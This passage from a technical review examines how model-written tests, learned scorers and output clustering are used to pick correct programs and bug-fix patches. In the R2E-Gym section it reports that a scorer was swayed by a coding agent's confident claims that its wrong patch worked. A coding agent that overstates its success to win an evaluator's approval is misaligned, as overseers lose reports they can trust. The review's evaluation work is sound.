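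*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls this a correlated failure, and argues that giving the tests to a separate agent helps only if that agent doesn't adopt the first agent's interpretation, for example by reading its code. Even then, two agents that run on the same model share its training data. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a model wrote tests after faulty code and could see that code, the tests detected only 14% of the faults, significantly fewer than tests written independently. CodeT avoids this by having the model write tests from the description alone, but the model can still misread the description both times.

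*CoSPlay* (2026) tries to separate such pairs. It looks for tests that only a few candidates pass, then asks the model to replace them, showing it the passing program as an example of wrong code. This can also go wrong, since a valid test may be so hard that only the few correct candidates pass it.

### Tests that separate nothing

If the model in the leap-year example had written tests only for 2023 and 2024, all five programs would have passed both. CodeT would have put them in one group and returned one of them, with a 60% chance that it was correct. That group would have scored 10, higher than the 9 that the correct group earned with better tests, so a high score does not mean that the tests checked much.

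Code coverage does little to reveal missing test cases. On HumanEval, the tests from the three Codex models ran about 95% of the statements in the reference solutions, which have only six statements on average, yet Chen and colleagues still found corner cases that no test reached. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) examined 261,566 tests by Qwen3-235B and found that they were mainly either easy tests that most candidate solutions pass or strict tests that most fail. A strict test may check an edge case, or it may be wrong.

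Weak tests can also lead a system to accept repairs that do harm. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026), a system kept 291 repairs because they improved its scores on generated tests, but 11 of them made the code worse. Two of the 11 made a program reject every web-header value that contains a space. The generated test used only "en-US", which has no space, and so missed valid values such as "gzip, deflate". Other regressions came from tests with wrong expected results, including one that required ten bytes of content from a five-byte buffer.

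*Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, by Liu, Xue and colleagues, keeps the generated inputs but drops the expected outputs, and compares the candidates' outputs with each other. This removes the harm from wrong expected outputs, but the method can still miss errors when the inputs cover too few cases.

### VALTEST: discarding the tests the model was unsure of

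Taherkhani and colleagues' method, VALTEST, looks for invalid tests before any candidate runs. It assumes that a model which makes up an expected output will have been less certain while writing it. Models write text in short pieces called tokens, and for each token VALTEST takes the five most probable options and calculates their entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability of each option. The entropy H is near zero when one option is much more likely than the rest, and higher when several are about equally likely. In the water-container puzzle described earlier, GPT-4o wrote the correct answer, 24, with an entropy of 0.1. Its wrong answers, 8 and 18, had entropies of 1.3 and 2.

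VALTEST calculates the average, maximum, minimum, sum and variance of the entropy, separately for the test's input and its expected output. A set of standard classifiers learns from these ten numbers which tests are valid, using tests labelled by running them on reference solutions. VALTEST keeps tests that score at least 0.75, and keeps at least three per function. A filter trained on other benchmarks did about as well as one trained on the same benchmark, so a new project may not need its own labelled tests.

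Taherkhani and colleagues tried this on tests written by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The average share of valid tests rose from 76% to 88% on HumanEval and from 62% to 87% on LeetCode problems. Across all 16 combinations of model and benchmark, the gain ranged from 8 to 29 percentage points.

VALTEST also discarded many good tests, keeping only 57% of the valid ones on average. Taherkhani and colleagues found that this lowered the share of mutants (deliberately altered programs) that the tests rejected by 3 to 7 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. The share fell from 86% to 85% for GPT-4o's LeetCode tests, but from 80% to 63% for Llama's HumanEval tests, of which VALTEST had kept about a quarter. An uncertain model may still be right, and its uncertainty is probably greatest on difficult inputs, so the filter risks removing the tests that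 would catch subtle bugs.

Repairing suspect tests instead of discarding them recovered some of this loss. When GPT-4o reasoned through the flagged LeetCode tests step by step and corrected them, the suites rejected 88% of the mutants. After the repairs, 85% of the tests were valid, compared with 94% after filtering and 75% originally.

VALTEST also helped Reflexion, an agent that revises its program after seeing test results, write better code. Reflexion used o3-mini to write code and GPT-4o to write tests. On BigCodeBench, a set of harder Python tasks, its success rate rose from 56% to 67% when VALTEST filtered the tests. Keeping only the first few tests for each function raised it to 63.5%, so about two-thirds of the improvement may have come from using fewer tests rather than from detecting invalid ones.

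VALTEST missed 177 of GPT-4o's 522 invalid HumanEval tests. It did worst on rounding and poorly when the description was ambiguous. One GPT-4o test expected a vowel-counting function to return 0 for an empty string. Taherkhani and colleagues labelled the test invalid because the reference solution crashes on that input, but many developers would say that the reference solution is at fault. VALTEST also can't detect a misreading that the model makes with high confidence, which is the kind most likely to appear in the programs as well.

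### Training a model to write correct tests that break wrong code

A test that expects the right answer on an easy input is valid but rejects almost no wrong programs. In *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write correct tests that expose a particular wrong program. In September 2026 they reported results for two small models, the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen.

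In the first stage, the model earned a reward for a test if a trusted solution gave the expected output, unless the model had copied the test from the problem description. In the second stage, a wrong program from the model's own recent attempts also had to fail the test. Training on the second stage's goal from the start did not work, because the smaller model almost never met both conditions and so had hardly any rewards to learn from. Xu and colleagues switched stages once about 75% of the tests were correct. The model also practised writing code throughout.

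To solve a new problem, the model writes 16 or 32 candidates and one test for each, runs every candidate on all the tests, and returns the candidate that passes the most. Xu and colleagues derive a limit on how often this picks a wrong program. The limit depends on four quantities:

- N is the number of candidates, at least one of which must be correct.
- K is the total number of tests.
- α is the chance that a test has a wrong expected output.
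- δ is the chance that a test is correct and fails a given wrong candidate. The bound uses the wrong candidate for which this chance is smallest.

P(wrong choice) ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−K(δ − α)² / 2)

The bound comes from comparing one correct candidate with one wrong rival. With probability at least δ, a test is correct and the rival fails it, which adds one point to the correct candidate's lead. The lead can shrink by a point only if the test is wrong, which has probability α. On average, the lead therefore grows by at least δ − α per test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent random quantities, makes it exponentially unlikely that the lead is still zero or negative after many tests. Adding up this probability over the wrong rivals, of which there are at most N − 1, gives the factor in front.

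For example, suppose there are 16 candidates, 10% of the tests are wrong, and at least 40% of the tests expose each wrong candidate. The chance of choosing a wrong candidate is then at most 17% with 100 tests and at most 0.2% with 200. If 25% of the tests are wrong, guaranteeing the 0.2% limit takes 800 tests, because the gap between the two percentages falls from 30 points to 15, and halving the gap quadruples the number of tests needed.

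The bound is pessimistic because it counts every wrong test as toxic, but its assumptions that tests are independent and that δ exceeds α are optimistic. If tests from one model repeat the same misreading, 200 of them may be only as informative as far fewer independent ones. A single subtle bug that few tests expose can push δ below α, and the bound then gives no guarantee. With 16 candidates and 16 tests, as in one of the experiments, δ − α would have to exceed 0.58 for the bound to fall below 100%.

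On TACO, a benchmark of programming problems, using its own tests to choose a solution raised the untrained 7-billion-parameter model's score from 14.4% to 18.7%. After training, the model solved 24.1% of problems with a single attempt and 35.4% when it used its tests. Training also raised the final result on LiveCodeBench, from 43.0% to 48.8%, but that improvement came from better code, since the tests added 14.5 points before training and 11.8 after. When the smaller model was trained only to write code, its tests were almost useless for choosing solutions on TACO (11.2% to 11.9%). Training it only to write tests lifted the result from 7.9% to 15.4%.

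Using four tests per candidate instead of one added only 1 to 2 points. More tests can't help when every candidate is wrong, and they help little when they repeat the same errors. For the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, the public tests that come with LiveCodeBench problems, fewer than three per problem on average, filtered candidates better (46.0%) than 32 tests the model wrote itself (43.0%). This kind of training also requires a trusted solution for every practice problem, but the trained model doesn't need one when it is in use.

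### Wrong programs often fail almost any test

A few trusted tests can do so well because many wrong programs are wrong on most inputs. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) examines ways to avoid running full test suites on every candidate program. The researchers had Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters write solutions to CodeContests problems, then filtered the solutions with random selections of the benchmark's own tests. When they used a single test, the choice of test changed the results by only about 3 percentage points. They conclude that wrong model-written programs tend to "fail broadly", so one test is about as good as another.

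The spread shows only that the tests were interchangeable on average, not that each wrong program fails most of them. The spread also depends on what counts as one test. A CodeContests test can contain many cases, and a program must get all of them right to pass. Orlanski and colleagues give a wrong solution to a problem that asks whether a string is some shorter string written twice. The program is wrong only for strings such as "aaa", which repeat a piece an odd number of times. It still fails the example test, because that test includes "aaa" among its ten strings.

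The benchmark also affects the results. Orlanski and colleagues also measured how many tokens of the 7-billion-parameter model's code they could discard after running one test or ten.

| Benchmark | Discarded after one test | Discarded after ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 88.9% | 93.4% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 22.9% | 37.9% |
| HumanEval | 8.4% | 18.8% |

The model got most CodeContests programs wrong and most HumanEval programs right, which explains much of the difference between the rows. But one test discarded 95% as much as ten tests did on CodeContests, and only 45% as much on HumanEval. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the HumanEval figure was 39%. When a model usually succeeds, its remaining errors affect fewer inputs, so a single test finds fewer of them.

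Chen and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with code-davinci-002. In one experiment, they put a single worked example back into each problem description and discarded candidates that failed it. On CodeContests, this raised the share of problems solved from 1.0% to 9.9%, and running CodeT on the remaining candidates gave 9.6%. On the easiest APPS problems, the example raised the share from 29.3% to 43.6%, and CodeT raised it further to 49.6%. The model's own tests helped when problems were easy enough for it to write good ones, but on the contest problems they gave no improvement over filtering with the example alone.

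## R2E-Gym: agents' tests used to choose a patch

CodeT chooses among short programs, and an agent that fixes bugs in a real project must choose among patches in the same way. It can attempt an issue several times and produce different patches, but it can submit only one. The project's existing tests show whether a patch breaks something that used to work, but they rarely show whether it fixes the bug, because nobody has written a test for that yet. SWE-bench Verified has hidden tests that check for the fix, so it can measure how well a system chooses, subject to the flaws described earlier.

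*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing a patch and then combined them. Its agent was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, fine-tuned on 3,321 successful repair attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent solved 34.4% of the 500 issues with one attempt at each. When it made 26 attempts at each issue, at least one patch passed the hidden tests for 64.4% of the issues, so a perfect way of choosing would solve that many.

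### Running tests, or reading the attempt

A second fine-tuned model of the same size, the testing agent, explores the codebase, reads the existing tests, and writes a script of ten tests meant to show whether a patch resolves the issue. Jain and colleagues sampled its output seven times per issue. The system first runs the project's existing tests and keeps only the patches that do best on them. Each remaining patch then gets one point for every generated test it passes.

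The other method runs no code. A 14-billion-parameter model reads the issue, the final patch and the full record of the attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output. The model answers YES if it predicts that the patch is correct and NO if not. The score uses the probabilities it gives to the two answers:

s = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

Jain and colleagues trained this scorer on 5,700 attempts, half of them successful.

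The combined method keeps only the patches that the scorer ranks highest, runs the tests on those, and adds each patch's test points to its score s from the scorer. Test points are whole numbers and s lies between 0 and 1, so among the remaining patches s only breaks ties. In an invented example, patches A, B, C and D have scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 and would pass 6, 8, 8 and 9 generated tests. If the method keeps three patches, it drops D, which would pass the most tests. B then wins with 8.7 points to C's 8.6 and A's 6.9.

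| How the system chooses among 26 patches | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| No choice (a single attempt) | 34.4% |
| Scorer alone | 42.8% |
| Tests alone, existing and generated | 43.7% |
| Scorer and existing tests | 47.4% |
| Scorer, existing tests and generated tests | 51.0% |
| Perfect chooser | 64.4% |

With either method alone, the share of issues solved soon stopped rising as the agent made more attempts. Choosing a correct patch whenever one was available would solve 30 percentage points more issues than a single attempt. The combined method achieved a little over half of that gain, but it still chose a wrong patch on 67 issues that had a correct one available.

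The project's existing tests added about 4.5 points to the scorer's result, and the generated tests added another 3.6, so a project with few tests of its own would probably gain less from this method. Starting from 16 attempts per issue, five more attempts raised the combined result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five more runs of the testing agent, which usually needed much less computing time, raised it to 49.3%.

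### Many tests don't separate the patches

A system that counts passed tests can't choose between two patches that pass the same number. To see how often the tests help, Jain and colleagues sorted the patches for each issue into correct and wrong. They say a test distinguishes the groups if at least one patch in one group passes it and no patch in the other does. Any other test doesn't help find the best patch.

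On most of the issues R2E-Gym examined, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones. Many tests passed on the unfixed code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed on the reference solution, mainly because the tests themselves contained errors or crashed.

Under this strict definition, a test that rejects 20 wrong patches does not count as distinguishing if one wrong patch passes it along with the correct ones. The more attempts an agent makes, the more likely it is that at least one wrong patch passes. A low rate therefore means that the tests often fail to separate correct patches from the best wrong ones, though they may still reject many wrong patches.

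As with CodeT, some of the generated tests were toxic, meaning that at least one wrong patch passed them and every correct patch failed. Such tests were rare overall, but on a small subset of issues they made up as much as 10% of the tests. That share matters because so few tests are distinguishing. Toxic tests count as distinguishing under the definition above, so if 20% of the tests for an issue are distinguishing and 10% are toxic, half of the distinguishing tests favour a wrong patch.

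The scorer partly protects against toxic tests, because the tests never judge patches that it ranks low. When Jain and colleagues let the tests judge all 26 patches, the combined result fell from 51.0% to 49.8%, which they think was probably due to toxic tests. A test that looks toxic may occasionally be right, because they count a patch as correct if it passes the hidden tests, which accept some wrong patches.

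### The scorer and the agent's own account

The scorer can tell apart patches that tie on the tests, but it is unreliable, classifying about 72% of attempts correctly. Jain and colleagues suspected that it was responding to how confident the agent sounded, so they trained further versions that read less of the record.

| What the scorer reads | Classified correctly | Issues solved, choosing among 26 |
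|---|---|---|
| Patch and full record | 71.8% | 42.8% |
| Record without the agent's reasoning | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

For one wrong SymPy patch that the scorer approved, they also looked at the scorer's attention weights, which measure how strongly a model draws on each part of its input. The two highest-weighted passages in the record were the agent's statements that its fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases.

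The SymPy case suggests that an agent can get a high score by declaring success, but the table supports a weaker claim. Removing the agent's reasoning lowered performance by 1.4 points, and removing the rest of the record as well lowered it by another 3.8. The rest of the record includes the output of the programs the agent ran, which is legitimate evidence about a patch, so some of the scorer's dependence on the record may be reasonable.

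### Choosing among patches in 2026

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, January 2026) compared several ways of choosing among the same patches. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and the newer Qwen3-Coder-30B, made 16 attempts at each issue. Stronger models did the checking, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 writing tests and other checking material and GPT-5 judging patches. Neither had access to the hidden tests or the reference solution. Every method used only the patch, not the record of the attempt, so that the agent's account wouldn't sway the result.

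| How the system chooses among 16 patches | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Patch whose text is most similar to the others | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Tests that Claude wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Similarity to a patch that Claude wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's estimate that the patch is correct | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Checklist that Claude wrote and GPT-5 applied | 40.6% | 54.2% |
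| Perfect chooser | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Choosing a patch with the generated tests worked only slightly better than picking the patch most similar to the others, which needs no tests or judge. This is a harder trial for tests than R2E-Gym's, because the system ran only the new tests and did not first eliminate patches that broke existing tests. With 500 issues, the gaps of a point or two between neighbouring rows are within the margin of error.

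For the winning method, Claude explores the codebase and writes a checklist of about 20 items, each weighted from 1 to 3. For a SymPy issue, one item is that the patch adds a particular method to a particular class. GPT-5 marks each item as met or not, and the patch's score is the weighted share of items it meets. A checklist gives partial credit, so it produces fewer ties than a handful of tests, and it can't crash the way a faulty test can. Writing the checklist and grading 16 patches cost $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for the tests.

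A checklist can also be too strict, like a test that requires one particular implementation. For 100 issues, GPT-5 reviewed cases in which a patch passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. It judged 54% of the objections substantial, such as a missed root cause or an unhandled edge case. It judged the other 46% to be of little use, for example because the checklist required a specific fix.

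*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, February 2026) reported a much larger gain. Its 32-billion-parameter agent solved 55.0% of the issues with one attempt and 68.2% when the paper's scorer chose among eight attempts. On the same attempts, the R2E-Gym scorer reached 59.4%, and a similar one from the OpenHands project reached 59.6%. The SWE-World scorer predicts the test results without running the tests, by writing an imagined test report and then a verdict of pass or fail.

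The comparison is unfair because Sun and colleagues give their scorer the reference solution and the hidden tests, and the other two get neither. A team with an unfixed bug couldn't use this scorer, so its 68.2% is weak evidence of how well a team could choose a patch in practice. Even with this help, the 32-billion-parameter version predicted the real test result correctly only 75% of the time on a separate set of attempts. The gain of four to five points from the other two scorers is a better guide to what a team could expect from reading attempts without running code.

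Choosing among patches can take more computation than writing them. In September 2026, *LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues) measured this with DeepSWE-Preview, a newer open agent that uses a version of the R2E-Gym method. Sixteen attempts took about 850,000 tokens per issue, and choosing among them took another 1,035,000, mostly because the scorer had to read the long record of each attempt in full.

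Han and colleagues replaced that first reading with a filter that uses the agent's hidden states, the internal numbers the model already computes as it writes. The filter compares them with stored states from successful and failed attempts at other tasks and keeps the more promising half. The scorer then reads only the few patches that remain after the tests. This reduced the tokens used to choose a patch to 392,000, while the share of issues solved rose from 59.3% to 60.1%.

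They also reran the method on new attempts by the original R2E-Gym agent. With 16 attempts per issue, the method solved 46.6% of issues without the new filter and 47.7% with it, both below the 49.4% that Jain and colleagues had reported. A much cruder filter, which keeps the half of attempts with the fewest steps, reached 47.6% on this agent. It compared less well on DeepSWE-Preview, where it reached 58.4%.

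### Pooling the tests from several attempts

Coding agents often write tests while they work, so a system that makes several attempts already has a supply of tests. These tests are weak evidence of whether the patch they were written for is correct. In *EGSS*, Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026) examined 500 attempts by an agent running Kimi-K2-Instruct, an open model. In 440 of them, the agent wrote tests, ran them and revised its patch in response, and 157 of those 440 patches (35.7%) were still wrong. With one attempt per issue, the same model fails 36.8% of the issues overall, so whether the agent had tested its patch was almost no help in predicting whether the patch was right.

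Mao and colleagues instead run each attempt's tests on the other attempts' patches. An agent collects the testing steps from every attempt and merges them into one suite, adding cases of its own. The system runs this suite on all the patches and discards those that pass too few tests. Three models then vote on the remaining patches.

| Model (eight attempts per issue) | One attempt | Judge and vote, no pooled tests | Pooled tests and vote | Perfect chooser |
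|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 63.2% | 70.0% | 72.2% | 78.8% |
| GLM-4.6 | 65.8% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 79.6% |

Choosing patches with the pooled tests gave results 2.2 and 3.6 points higher than scoring the same patches with a judging agent and a vote. Much of the gain over a single attempt came from making more attempts and choosing among them by any sensible method.

### 5,000 runs with and without new tests

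Writing tests may be a waste of effort for an agent if the tests do little to show whether its own patch is correct. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using 5,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They took 3,000 published runs, one per issue for each of six models. The models came from the best families on one of the benchmark's leaderboards in December 2025. All six used mini-SWE-agent, a simple framework in which the model works through a command line. Its standard instructions recommend testing edge cases but let the model decide how.

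| Model | Issues on which it wrote a test file | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and came within three points of the top score. The two models that wrote test files most often were among the three weakest. The models also differ in other ways, so their scores don't isolate the effect of testing. The agents ran their new tests an average of 6.5 times on issues they failed to solve and 4.8 times on issues they solved, but this may be because a model tests more when it is struggling.

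Chen and colleagues therefore changed the instructions and reran four of the models on all 500 issues. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and told Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none.

| Model | New instruction | Issues with a test file, before and after | Change in issues solved | 95% interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
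| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% → 95.6% | 0 | −2.8 to +2.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% → 97.8% | −5 | −3.4 to +1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write none | 97.6% → 30.2% | −13 | −6.4 to +1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write none | 88.4% → 14.6% | −9 | −5.8 to +2.2 |

None of the changes in the number of issues solved was statistically significant, but token use changed a lot. Kimi read 49% fewer tokens per issue when told not to write tests, and DeepSeek read 33% fewer. GPT-5.2 produced 20% more tokens when told to write tests and solved the same number of issues.

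The experiment compares writing new test files with not writing them, and both groups could test in other ways. The models told to write no tests could still run the project's existing ones or check a patch with a line of code typed at the command line. Chen and colleagues counted a file as a test only if its name followed the usual pattern, such as starting with "test", so even GPT-5.2's 2.4% doesn't mean that it left its patches unchecked.

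Kimi also didn't follow the instruction on nearly a third of the issues, which would make any effect look smaller. The intervals also include a real loss, of up to 6.4 points, or 32 issues, for Kimi. On the 373 issues where DeepSeek wrote a test file in the first run and none in the second, it solved 49 only in the first run and 28 only in the second. That drop may partly be chance, because DeepSeek had done better than usual in the first runs that contained test files, and a repeat would tend to be closer to its average. Each model also ran only once under each set of instructions, and some of the published runs used a different version of the framework.

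The agents often wrote print statements instead of the kind of test used in this report's other cases. A print statement displays a result and leaves the agent to decide whether it looks right, while an assertion compares the result with an expected value and fails if they differ. In the files from the five models that wrote tests regularly, print statements that displayed program values outnumbered assertions by about three to one or more. On the issues it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 such print statements and five assertions. Print statements can't be used to score other patches because they don't specify an expected output.

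The study also didn't have the agents choose among several patches, which is where tests added a few points in the R2E-Gym and EGSS results. GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues under each set of instructions, including 27 in each run that it failed in the other. It solved 386 in at least one of the two runs, so choosing perfectly between the two patches for each issue would have raised its score from 71.8% to 77.2%.

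## Functional clustering and DiffCodeGen: comparing outputs when no correct answer is known

In the earlier cases, models often wrote tests with good inputs but wrong expected outputs. A system can avoid that problem by using only the inputs. It samples many programs for one task, runs them all on the same inputs, and groups programs with identical outputs into agreement clusters. It then returns a program from the largest cluster, or declines to answer if that cluster is too small.

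### Ten programs in three clusters

Suppose a model writes ten programs for the leap-year function, and the system runs them on four years without knowing the right answers.

| Programs | 2023 | 2024 | 1900 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six that follow the full rule | false | true | false | true |
| Three that omit the rule for years divisible by 400 | false | true | false | false |
| One that checks only divisibility by 4 | false | true | true | true |

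The largest cluster holds six of the ten programs, so the system's confidence is 0.6. It returns one of those six if the threshold is 0.5, but returns nothing if the threshold is 0.7, and a person then has to write the function or choose between the versions.

The 0.6 estimates how often the model writes a program that behaves this way, not the probability that the program is correct. Like CodeT's scores, it also depends on the inputs. Without the year 2000 as an input, the first two rows would form one cluster with a confidence of 0.9, enough to pass the 0.7 threshold.

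### Functional clustering

In the MIT master's thesis *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering*, Ravuri (2025) tested this method on 219 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku each wrote 50 programs per problem, and GPT-4o wrote the inputs. Like CodeT, the method relies on wrong programs failing in many different ways.

A single program from these models was wrong about 65% of the time. Ravuri chose thresholds of 0.34, 0.45 and 0.57 to limit the error rate to 2%, 1% and 0%, respectively.

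| How the system answers | Solved, all 219 tasks | Solved, 212 tasks with one right output |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, no errors allowed | 15.1% | 15.6% |
| Clustering, up to 1% errors | 16.4% | 25.5% |
| Clustering, up to 2% errors | 31.1% | 36.8% |
| One program, no check | 34.0% | 35.1% |
| Always return the largest cluster | 49.3% | 50.9% |
| Perfect chooser | 66.7% | 68.9% |

The last column leaves out seven tasks that accept several right outputs, such as a list in any order, which the method can't handle.

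At the 2% error limit, the system solved about as many tasks as a single program would, and it turned most of the wrong answers into refusals. But when no errors were allowed, it answered only a small share of tasks, fewer than one in six.

Ravuri describes the 2% as the error rate among returned answers, but the numbers fit only if it is a share of all tasks. Raising the limit from 0% to 1% increased the number of solved tasks from 33 to 54 out of 212. With 54 right answers, a single wrong one would make the error rate among returned answers 1.8%, which is over the 1% limit. If the limit is a share of all tasks, 2% allows four wrong answers alongside 78 right ones, so nearly 5% of the returned programs could be wrong, which is still far below 65%.

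Ravuri also chose the thresholds on the same tasks that produced the results. Even without that problem, finding no errors in 33 answers is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 9%. The thresholds don't carry over between benchmarks. On the easier HumanEval problems, with GPT-4o alone, the three thresholds were 0.70, 0.76 and 0.84. A team would need some tasks with known answers to set its own thresholds.

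A stronger model's confident answers aren't necessarily more reliable. Ravuri set each model's threshold so that it solved as many tasks as it would with single attempts. At these thresholds, about one in ten returned answers was wrong for GPT-4o, one in eight for the newer GPT-4.1, and more than one in three for Claude 3 Haiku.

The thesis also gives a mathematical guarantee. If a behaviour's true share of the model's programs is C, the chance that it reaches a higher threshold τ in a sample of n programs is at most exp(−nD), where

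D = τ ln(τ/C) + (1 − τ) ln((1 − τ)/(1 − C))

With 100 programs, a threshold of 0.6 and a true share of 0.4, the chance that the sampled share reaches the threshold is at most about 3 in 10,000. This limits the risk from bad luck in sampling, but not the chance that the common behaviour is wrong. If 70% of a model's programs share a mistake, a larger sample makes the system more likely to accept it.

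### DiffCodeGen: inputs from a fuzzer

A model that writes inputs may overlook the ones that matter. DiffCodeGen, which He and colleagues described in May 2026, instead gets its inputs from a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program thousands of times on randomly altered inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input runs. When an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and varies it further. For example, if a leap-year program has a separate branch for century years, the fuzzer will keep the first century year it tries.

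DiffCodeGen samples 18 programs, fuzzes one of them for a minute, and runs all 18 on the inputs the fuzzer collected. The choice of program should matter little, according to He and colleagues, because the model wrote all of them from the same description. But it could matter in some cases. For example, a leap-year program that checks only divisibility by 4 has no branch for century years, so the fuzzer may not keep a century year as an input.

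Functional clustering separates two programs if their outputs differ on even one input, but DiffCodeGen can group programs that differ on some inputs. It measures the distance between two programs as the share of inputs on which their outputs differ, then merges the closest groups until two clusters remain. It returns the program in the larger cluster with the smallest total distance to the others.

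In the leap-year example, the full-rule programs differ from each of the other two kinds on one input in four, so DiffCodeGen could merge them with either. If it merges them with the three programs that omit the 400 rule, each full-rule program has a total distance of 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 to the other programs in the cluster, and each of those three has 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. DiffCodeGen therefore returns a full-rule program, as it would after the other merger. Unlike functional clustering, it always returns a program, however small the majority.

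He and colleagues compared it with two methods that use a language model to choose among the same number of programs. In the majority vote, the model writes test cases and the system picks the program that agrees with the others most often. In SkyCoder, the model writes inputs meant to tell pairs of programs apart, and each program in a pair scores a point whenever its output matches the other's. None of the methods could use the benchmark's public tests.

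| Share of LiveCodeBench tasks solved | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 29.4% | 44.8% | 47.4% | 40.9% |
| Majority vote | 37.5% | 50.8% | 45.5% | 46.6% |
| SkyCoder | 35.6% | 46.1% | 44.2% | 47.7% |
| DiffCodeGen | 38.9% | 47.9% | 54.0% | 54.4% |

DiffCodeGen beat SkyCoder with every model and lost to the majority vote only with the 14-billion-parameter one. He and colleagues ran this comparison once. When they repeated DiffCodeGen three times on a later set of LiveCodeBench problems, its scores varied by less than a point.

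DiffCodeGen also helped a stronger model, GPT-5 nano, raising the share of problems solved from 88.5% to 91.2% on the set in the table and from 82.5% to 87.1% on the later set. This removed about a quarter of the model's errors. Most of the benefit came from the first few programs. With GPT-4.1 nano, the share solved was 47.4% with one program, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18. Clustering added little, since returning the most central of all 18 programs without clustering solved 53.4%.

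DiffCodeGen's main advantage is that it uses fewer input tokens and less time. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it used 1.1 million input tokens over the whole benchmark, about 4% of SkyCoder's 27.2 million and 16% of the majority vote's 6.9 million. With GPT-4o mini, it took 22 minutes, compared with 9.9 hours for SkyCoder. The saving in output tokens was much smaller, because every method has to write the 18 programs.

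He and colleagues also tried replacing the clustering step with a judge, GPT-4.1 mini, which was given the fuzzer's inputs and the programs' outputs. When the judge rated each program separately, it did better than clustering on the weakest model's programs (50.9% against 46.4%) and about the same on the other two models', but it used about 14 million extra tokens.

All of this applies to contest problems, whose inputs are numbers and text. Fuzzers can't easily generate inputs such as database connections or custom objects, and programs that use randomness or the current time may produce different outputs even when they are correct. Comparing patches for a large project would be harder.

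### When most programs share a mistake

When the most common behaviour is wrong, clustering returns a wrong program with high confidence. Ravuri found four such tasks in HumanEval. One asks for a function that sorts integers by the sum of their digits. The reference solution treats only the first digit of a negative number as negative, so −12 has a sum of −1 + 2 = 1. The description only hints at this rule in an example. After Ravuri added a clarifying sentence to each of the four descriptions, GPT-4o produced correct programs with high confidence.

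Ravuri attributes the remaining confident errors to misread descriptions, but the LiveCodeBench results suggest a second cause. When Ravuri left out the tasks on which the models had overlooked a constraint, the share solved with no errors rose from 15.6% to 27.3%. Also leaving out the tasks on which they had chosen an unsuitable algorithm raised it to 43.1%. So models can agree on a method that doesn't work even when they have understood the question. A user couldn't reach these higher figures in practice, because identifying such tasks requires the right answers.

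Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, gives a more recent example of agreement on wrong code. In November 2026, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 each wrote programs for ten short requests with planted contradictions. One request was for a function that showed the last four digits of a card number but never more than a quarter of the digits. These rules conflict for short numbers, and all three programs showed three digits.

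In eight of the ten tasks, the three programs returned identical outputs on every call Shashank tried, including 3.6 million calls for one task. A clustering system would have reported a confidence of 1.0 for each of these eight tasks. All 30 programs violated the request but passed the tests written by the models that produced them. The models resolved the contradiction in clearly different ways in only one task, an online checkout, where comparing outputs would have exposed it.

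No program could have fully satisfied these requests, so the study doesn't show how often models make the same mistakes on ordinary tasks. The repeated Knight–Leveson experiment measures that. The models' written summaries named the contradictions in 25 of 30 cases, but a system that compares only outputs would miss those warnings.

Mixing models may help when only one of them makes a particular mistake. Ravuri reports that using two models instead of one halved the remaining errors while the system answered the same share of tasks. Shashank's three models all came from one company, and other companies' models might have made different choices.

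### When invalid inputs split correct programs

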